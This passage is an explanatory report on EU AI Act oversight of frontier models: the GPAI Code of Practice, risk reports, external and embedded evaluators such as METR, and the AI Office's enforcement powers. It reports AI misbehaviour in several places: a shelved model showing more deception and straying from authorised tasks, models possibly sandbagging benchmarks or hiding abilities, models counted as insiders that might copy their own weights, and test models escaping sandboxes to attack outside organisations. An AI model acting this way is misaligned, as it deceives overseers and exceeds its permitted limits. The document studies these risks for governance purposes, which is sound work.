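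One reply is that nobody knows what score on a hacking test means a model is too dangerous. Samwald and colleagues concede that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and a number fixed in July 2025 could have been out of date within months. The company also has to justify its tiers to the AI Office. If it moves a threshold after a bad result, it must record how and why in a changelog and send the AI Office the new version of its framework. The threshold doesn't bind the AI Office, because Article 55 applies regardless of what is in the framework.

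This is a fair defence of leaving the numbers out of the Code. But leaving them out works only if the AI Office scrutinises companies' justifications and rejects bad ones, and the Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. An early test is the "marginal-risk" clause, under which a company may consider advancing its models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. Without limits on its use, each company could cite its least careful rival as a justification. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that such clauses are for exceptional circumstances and need appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

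A company can still withhold a model that fails its own standards. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's account that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI has signed the Code, and Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported in July on how it matches its safety work to the Code. But OpenAI cited its own standards as the reason for shelving the model, so the case is not evidence that the Act caused the decision.

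The reported problems also concerned the model's tendencies more than its capabilities. The Code, which calls these tendencies "propensities", requires companies to base risk tiers on capabilities but lets them decide whether to include propensities too. A framework that met only the minimum might have had no tier that covered these problems, although the company would still have had to weigh the test results.

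### Safeguards and security

When the risk is too high, the company usually adds safeguards and tests again. It can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or give access only to vetted users. The safeguards must suit the way the company releases the model. For example, a filter on the company's servers has no effect on copies of the model that people download and run themselves.

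The company must also protect the model from theft, starting by specifying which attackers it wants to keep out. These must include non-state groups, which the Code describes as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They must also include insiders, and the model itself counts as a possible insider that might try to copy its own weights elsewhere. The listed measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, and a check at least every six months on who and what has access. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. These duties don't apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

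### The Model Report

The company compiles all this in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it submits an interim version without delay.

The report must explain in detail why the risk is acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and under what foreseeable conditions the argument would fail. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks and describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It must also compare the risk from the safeguarded model with the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much of the company's case depends on the safeguards.

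The company attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. Five is so few that a random draw from the 100 in the hacking test would include no successful attack about half the time. The company must also add any other transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample.

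If the company changes a released model in a way that materially undermines its safety case, it must repeat the full assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. Giving the model more tools or more computing time per answer can be enough to trigger this requirement. The company must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

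The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from them. The members of Parliament who criticised the final text also alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency.

### Who owns the risk and who checks it

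Commitment 8 of the Code requires the company to divide up responsibility for systemic risk. Companies can choose their own structure, but the Code describes one that it presumes to be sufficient, if it suits the risks involved:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | Oversees how the company manages risk |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Manage the risks their own work creates, and respond to incidents |
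| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products | Supports and monitors risk management, and carries out risk assessments |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Tells the board whether the whole process is adequate |

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret this commitment. It focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for that division. It interprets the text according to its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries.

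The main question for an in-house evaluator is who she reports to. In the Code's structure, the executive responsible for risk assessments must not also run research or product development. If she reports to the head of research, the person who wants to release the model also controls her budget and promotion. The Code doesn't forbid this, but the company then can't rely on the presumption and must defend its own arrangement. The auditors' task is to tell the board whether the whole process is adequate, including whether she had the time and access she needed, not simply to repeat her tests.

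The board and executives must make sure the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and compute. The company must also promote a healthy risk culture. Signs of this may include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

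### When something goes wrong after release

The company must monitor the model after release through user feedback, bug bounties, public forums and similar sources. CADE reports that the AI Office has shown signatories how data on real-world use can supplement tests done before release. If the model contributes to a serious incident, directly or indirectly, the company must send the AI Office a first report by a deadline that depends on the harm. The deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

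| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply if the company has good reason to suspect a link but hasn't proved one. The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

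The final report must include a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. The evaluation team will probably have to reconstruct these from logs, so the company must start keeping the relevant records before an incident occurs. A serious incident, or even a near miss, can undermine the argument that the risk was acceptable. If it does, the company has to repeat the full assessment and update its Model Report.

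## Evaluating a model as an independent outsider

If the company with the 400-billion-parameter model has signed the *Code of Practice* (2025), it must usually have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to running its own tests. Suppose it approaches an eight-person firm that specialises in measuring how well models can hack.

Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could try to comply without them. It would then have to convince the AI Office that its own tests were enough. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a page published in October 2026, describes outside evaluators as a key element of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

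### When a company can do without an outsider

A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025. The signatory must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

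The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that is likely to make it riskier.

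So if the company later releases a cheaper version of its model that scores the same or lower, the company doesn't need a new outside evaluation. A version that is better at programming but no better at biology might need an outside evaluation only for cyber offence.

This is a sensible way to avoid wasting evaluators' time on trivial variants. Its weakness is that the company runs the benchmarks itself. A model that deliberately scored low on them would look eligible for the exemption.

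The company can also go ahead without an outside evaluator if it has searched and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must start the search early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If the search fails, the company must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify any exemption it uses in the Model Report.

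The exemptions can also build on each other. As the Code is worded, a safe reference model need not have had an outside evaluation, so a company that found no evaluator for one model could use that model to exempt the next, as long as the next was no more dangerous.

### What the evaluator gets before release

To be adequately qualified, the eight-person firm needs significant expertise in the risk and experience in evaluating models. It must also have appropriate information security, and agree to protect confidential business information if it needs access to any.

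The company must give an outside evaluator adequate access, information, time and other resources. The same standards apply as for the in-house team, including the guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. Negotiating a contract and checking the evaluator's security take more time, so a month before release is too late to start looking for an evaluator.

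The company may not store or analyse the firm's test inputs and outputs without the firm's express permission. Otherwise the company could learn what the tests were and adjust the model to pass them.

The company must attach any available reports from its outside evaluators to the Model Report, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators must keep control over publishing their findings. But the Code sets no deadline by which a company must let an evaluator hired before release publish, so the evaluator should agree on one in its contract, before it finds anything that could embarrass the company.

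### Testing after release, and the safe harbour

The Code has separate rules for studying a model once it is on the market. Unless the model is similar in safety to a reference model, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where available. The company can provide access through an API (a connection that lets the evaluator's software send requests to the model), on its own premises or on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It must also publish its criteria for choosing among applicants.

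Free access matters most to small evaluators, because running a large model thousands of times is expensive. Otherwise the Code does little for them. Small and medium-sized *providers* can ask the AI Office for support in arranging external evaluations, but the Code has no equivalent provision for small evaluators. An eight-person firm has to meet, and pay for, the same standard of information security as a large consultancy.

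Evaluators who test released models also get a safe harbour, which is a promise not to retaliate against people who test in good faith. Appel, in an account of a Princeton workshop, reports that one speaker, Elazari, saw expanded safe-harbour agreements as a success in computer security research and argued that AI lacked enough protection for third-party evaluators. Under the Code, a signatory takes no legal or technical action against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find, provided they:

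- don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- don't intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and delete any they come across as soon as the law allows;
- don't intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety;
- don't use their findings to threaten the company or anyone else;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

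That procedure can't let the company delay publication beyond 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

The promise would stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account in retaliation. The company could still refuse to work with her again, which may be what a small firm fears most. The promise also can't bind anyone else, such as a prosecutor or a customer whose data she saw. It appears in the part of the Code on monitoring released models, so an evaluator hired before release would do well to have it repeated in the contract.

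### Who counts as qualified and independent

When a company says it found nobody qualified, the claim is hard to check because "significant expertise" and "independent" can mean many things. The AI Office has begun to define them more precisely. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to a workshop on the standards that evaluators should meet when providers engage them. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models and their systemic risks, a record of influential work on governing such evaluations, or both. The workshop did not cover the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate models.

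At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It had selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended. The European Commission says the aim is that evaluators should know the risk area, have the skills to assess it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The proposal includes separate scoring criteria for financial and management independence. Participants suggested clarifying those criteria and the scoring system as a whole.

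The proposal got positive feedback along with questions and concerns. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in a written report on 21 October 2026. The report sets out the Office's current views, which it may revise as the field develops. The Office says it aims to develop and communicate a scoring system "or parts of it", so companies and evaluators may not see every detail of how they are scored.

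How strictly organisations are scored will affect how often companies can do without an outside evaluator. If it is clear which organisations score well, a company will struggle to say that it looked and found nobody, but if very few meet the standard, more companies will be able to say so truthfully. Independence may be a harder requirement to meet than expertise, because people who understand frontier models well enough to test them often know the people who build them.

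### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has done several outside reviews of this kind of safety argument. One was of the risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in August 2026. The public version is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low" for high-stakes settings.

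The argument for "low" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

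Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter its conclusions.

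METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic had trained them well or could contain them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. An argument based on limited capabilities also gets weaker as models improve, so METR's agreement about the models of July 2026 is weak evidence about later models.

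After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for outside review, although readers still have to rely on METR's account of what the examples showed.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) also judged the conclusion separately from the evidence. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but later information, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", the kind of small mistake a second reader is good at catching.

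Anthropic arranged the October review voluntarily, and it was not an audit under the AI Act. METR had no legal powers over the company and issued no certificate of compliance. The Act's notified bodies check certain high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. The review alone probably wouldn't satisfy the Code's requirement for an external model evaluation either, because in it METR assessed a written argument and ran no tests of its own.

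### Moving evaluators into the company

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. But the company can still redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

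In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, the AI Office defines an embedded evaluation as an approach in which qualified independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. An ordinary external evaluator tests a model that the provider hands over, while an embedded one can also see how the provider trains, uses and monitors its models, including those it never releases.

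METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what closer access can produce. METR staff worked with the company for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). They did not request or receive hands-on access to the unreleased models.

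METR concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, but readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

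Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but it removed nothing. In November, when METR had seen far more, Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence from the public. An evaluator with greater access sees more evidence, but also more that the company wants to keep secret, so the public may get a better-informed conclusion that is harder to check.

Even so, the private evidence changed what METR could say. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. After seeing that version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning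 threshold.

The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. It has asked for proposals, will also use them to choose participants, and will circulate a document combining them before the workshop. One example it gives is an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people have signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The table sets some of the AI Office's questions beside the letter's answers.

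| Question for the workshop | Answer in the open letter |
|---|---|
| What access should embedded evaluators have? | The same as highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties |
| What may they publish? | Their methods, findings and evidence, the access they had and the terms of the evaluation |
| When may a company redact or delay a report? | Only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety, and only for a limited time |
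| What safeguards does their independence need? | No ownership or control by AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no pay that depends on the findings |
| Who should grade evaluators, if anyone? | None |

The letter gives no figure for the time limit, and "intellectual property" could cover a lot, so Anthropic might well argue that its November redactions met the letter's terms. Several signatories run or work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they have an interest in companies buying more of it. That doesn't make their conditions wrong, and the ones on independence and transparency would restrict evaluators as well as companies.

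The AI Office also plans to discuss whether individual evaluators should rotate and whether they need a cooling-off period. Both are ways to stop people who spend months inside a company from starting to think like its employees.

### Who pays, and who gets to look inside

An evaluator that depends on a provider's fees has a reason not to upset the provider. Tech Policy Press cites research on financial auditing that found such incentives push auditors towards findings that suit management. Its main example is Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The eight-person firm is more exposed to this pressure than Arthur Andersen was, since one AI company might provide half its income.

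A rule against all payment for evaluations would leave the work to organisations with rich donors. The open letter permits fees as long as they don't depend on the result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

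Refusing payment has not satisfied METR's critics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

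The point about social ties is fair, and a scoring system based only on money and management would miss them. Still, METR published unwelcome findings about Anthropic in May, October and November. That is some evidence that METR can be critical, though it doesn't show what METR would do if a finding threatened a major release.

Outsiders usually get much less access than METR did. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites research showing that they typically have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model requests and read its answers but cannot examine its weights or activations. A black-box tester might find that a model refuses to help with an attack, but would struggle to tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

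Providers have reasons for caution. A stolen helpful-only model could help attackers, and details of training methods are very valuable to competitors. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A provider may also lose customers if an outside team needs eight weeks and a rival doesn't wait.

The fear of leaks is a better reason to control access than to refuse it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks, and examine how to give them deeper access securely. An evaluator can study activations on the provider's computers without taking a copy of the weights. Delay is harder to avoid, but the provider can reduce it by choosing evaluators before it finishes training the model.

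SE Gyges's point about revocable access also applies to the eight-person firm. The Code obliges the company to give its evaluators adequate access, but the firm can enforce this only as far as its contract allows. If the company withdraws access partway through the evaluation, the firm can tell the AI Office, which can demand its own access to the model.

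## Evaluating a model for the AI Office

Suppose the AI Office reads the company's Model Report on its 400-billion-parameter model and isn't convinced by the hacking test, in which the model solved 12 tasks out of 100. The company used that score to justify lighter safeguards. The AI Office can ask for the underlying data. If it still has doubts after seeing the data, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Unlike the external evaluators a company hires, these experts work for the regulator, which can fine a company that refuses them access.

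Nobody appears to have evaluated a model for the AI Office yet. In early December 2026, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### From a conversation to a fine

Contact between the AI Office and a company usually starts with informal technical discussions, in which the company answers questions voluntarily. The law firm BCLP describes the Commission's approach to enforcement as "collaborative, staged, and proportionate". Companies that follow the Code can expect the Commission to focus on whether they keep to it.

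The first formal step is a request for documents or information under Article 91. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says the request can cover technical documentation, training-data summaries and Model Reports. For the hacking test, the AI Office might ask for the transcripts, the scoring code and the number of attempts the model had at each task.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board. The first is to check whether the company complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for which the article doesn't require the AI Office to have asked for documents first. Before requesting access to the model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue"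 with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

Under Article 93, the AI Office can then require the company to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the expert found, for example, that the model solved 72% of the tasks when given ten attempts, the AI Office could demand the stricter safeguards. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

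The last step is a fine under Article 101. Christoph puts the maximum at 1% of turnover for companies that withhold information or access, but the usual 3% maximum applies to them too.

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, allows it to request information, access or measures before it opens proceedings for a fine. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures before then, such as keeping a model off the market. Interim measures require a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach.

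### What the scientific panel can trigger

The AI Office also has a panel of outside scientists who can alert it to risks. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in universities.

If the panel suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The alert can lead to an evaluation under Article 92 or to the designation of a model below the compute threshold. The AI Office or the Commission decides whether to act, and either can do so without an alert.

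According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of models. It also discussed how far people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a call for applications. This saves time, but a scientist who voted for an alert about a model might then test that model. The company could reasonably worry that she had already made up her mind. The procedural rules mostly concern ties to AI companies and don't address this problem.

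### Access to the model

The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after enforcement began. When the Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and can include:

- an API, or internal access of the kind employees have;
- the source code and the model's weights;
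- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running.

The Commission can ask for all the access the company's own staff have, and more if the evaluation needs it. An expert with the model's weights can fine-tune it to remove its refusals and see what it could do without them. If the expert can change the system's state as it runs, they can test whether the model behaves differently when it no longer detects that it is being tested.

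The decision can also set minimum speeds. Giving the model ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks takes 10,000 runs, and a company that offered full access through a very slow connection could make it impossible to finish them before the deadline. The regulation forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the company could read the test questions and train the model on them, or work out which requests came from the Commission and treat them differently.

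Companies use the same logs to notice when someone is stealing a model, so switching them off removes a safeguard just when an outsider has access to the weights. It also leaves the company without its own record if it wants to dispute the results. An evaluator should therefore keep a complete log herself, and ask the Commission to have logging switched off only for her test traffic where possible.

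### Choosing the experts

The Commission normally selects experts through a public call that states the criteria. It can use a call to draw up a standing list and then appoint experts from it without another selection. It can also buy evaluation work through the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources she shares with AI companies. It must also consider earlier evaluations she did for the Commission, and her contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. She must declare her interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

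If the eight-person firm that tested the model for the company before release applied to test it for the AI Office a few months later, it would have to disclose that contract, along with any contract with a competitor. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but doesn't say that they disqualify anyone. A strict reading would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since AI companies are the main customers for that work. A lenient one would let the firm check its own earlier results. The Commission could sensibly accept past work for a competitor more readily than past work on the model under investigation.

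Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate information security throughout the appointment. Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, the professional secrecy rule for EU officials, also applies to them, even after the work ends. An evaluator who wants to publish a paper about the model should agree on this with the Commission before she starts.

The company can send the Commission reasoned observations if it thinks an expert doesn't meet the criteria, but it can't veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the company right, if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert's security fails. The standard for objections is high, probably because a company could otherwise delay an evaluation by contesting one expert after another.

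### Evidence that has to survive a challenge

If the evaluation leads towards a fine, the company will look for weaknesses in it. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, but annexes that contain only evidence don't count towards the limit, so the company can attach a full set of its own tests to challenge the evaluation.

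On request, the company receives every document mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Outside lawyers and outside technical experts working for the company can see much more of the file without redactions, as long as they keep the contents to themselves. They don't get the Commission's internal documents.

The AI Office's evaluator should expect another specialist to try to reproduce her work. If she reported that the model solved 72% of the tasks, that specialist would ask how many attempts it had, which tools it could use, and whether a real attacker could have done the same. The Code's scientific standards for in-house tests would be a sensible minimum, although the implementing regulation doesn't mention them.

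The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after the conduct ends if it was continuous. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in the EU's Court of Justice extends this limit. A company could still be arguing in 2036 about a test it ran in 2026, so it would be unwise to delete the transcripts once the model is obsolete.

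### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August. Some accounts therefore give too late a date, 29 August, for the first public confirmation. The Commission confirmed the requests again at a press briefing on 1 September (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

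The AI Office sent two sets of questions to some developers of the most advanced models. The first was about the protections, including physical security, that they use to stop people or AI from stealing a model. The second was about how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

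The Commission sent the other set, which concerned copyright, to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered its informal questions.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, takes the requests to mean that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose and carry systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative if they need one, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The safety questions suggest that providers should also keep records that even a company with an excellent security team might neglect, such as which version of the model each outside evaluator received and why the company rejected a recommendation.

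The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request to a company that doesn't reply, and the company then risks a fine for not answering.

In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. It had found that the documents they provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

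Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The replies also matter for a possible evaluation, because the AI Office can test a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered isn't enough.

### Inspectors and auditors for AI systems

The AI Office has different powers over the AI systems it supervises. These systems include those built on a model from the same corporate group and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Even when the model comes from the same group, national authorities generally still supervise regulated products, systems for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

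The European Parliament and Council set out these powers in Articles 75 to 75d. The table compares them with the powers over models.

| | Models | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Requests under Article 91 | Simple requests, or decisions that oblige the company to answer |
| Technical access | Evaluation, with access as deep as the weights and hosting infrastructure | Orders to give access to the system and explain it |
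| Company premises | No power of entry in Articles 91 to 93 | Officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms |
| Outside help | Independent experts | Independent experts and auditors, and staff from national authorities |
| Costs | No equivalent rule in the implementing regulation | The AI Office can recover the full cost from a company that broke the rules |

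If the company built a recruitment tool on its own model, officials could go to its Dublin office, ask the engineer who ran the bias tests to explain them, and record her answers. If the company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't question whether the investigation is necessary.

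The rules on outside auditors are much less detailed than those on model experts. Article 75a requires auditors to be independent but doesn't define the term. The 12-month review of contracts and the company's right to object to an expert come from the implementing regulation, which covers only evaluations of models. No specific rule covers an auditor who recently worked for a competitor. The AI Office should apply the same tests to both groups.

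A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will. The AI Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and on binding commitments. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, it can use these powers mainly to enforce the bans, the transparency duties and AI literacy.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

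The incidents that prompted the autumn's questions happened during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that two models escaped a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

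The argument that the Act doesn't apply rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on models and systems before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. A model in a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments, is an obvious example. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers read the exemption as putting testing outside the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

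Some duties, however, clearly start before release, such as notifying the Commission before a large training run, as the law firm Steptoe points out. The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market because of an apparent breach, which suggests that a breach can occur before release. But a procedural regulation can't extend the Act's scope, and a duty to notify the Commission about a model isn't a duty to contain it during experiments.

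The Act more clearly covers some internal use, because the Commission counts it as placing a model on the market, as the law firm Freshfields notes. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, goes further and argues that the Act can apply to systems a company uses only internally, and even to a foreign company whose EU staff receive the output of a system running abroad. On this view, a model that writes code for the company's products could be covered before any customer sees it, though a model used only in experiments still wouldn't be.

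Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest if the company already sells a similar model. The Code requires the company to repeat its assessment when it has reason to doubt its earlier conclusions, and an escape in the laboratory would be a good reason. The Commission could then investigate what the company did about the model on sale, without claiming authority over the experiment. If the escaped model was itself already on the EU market, the exemption for work before release wouldn't apply.

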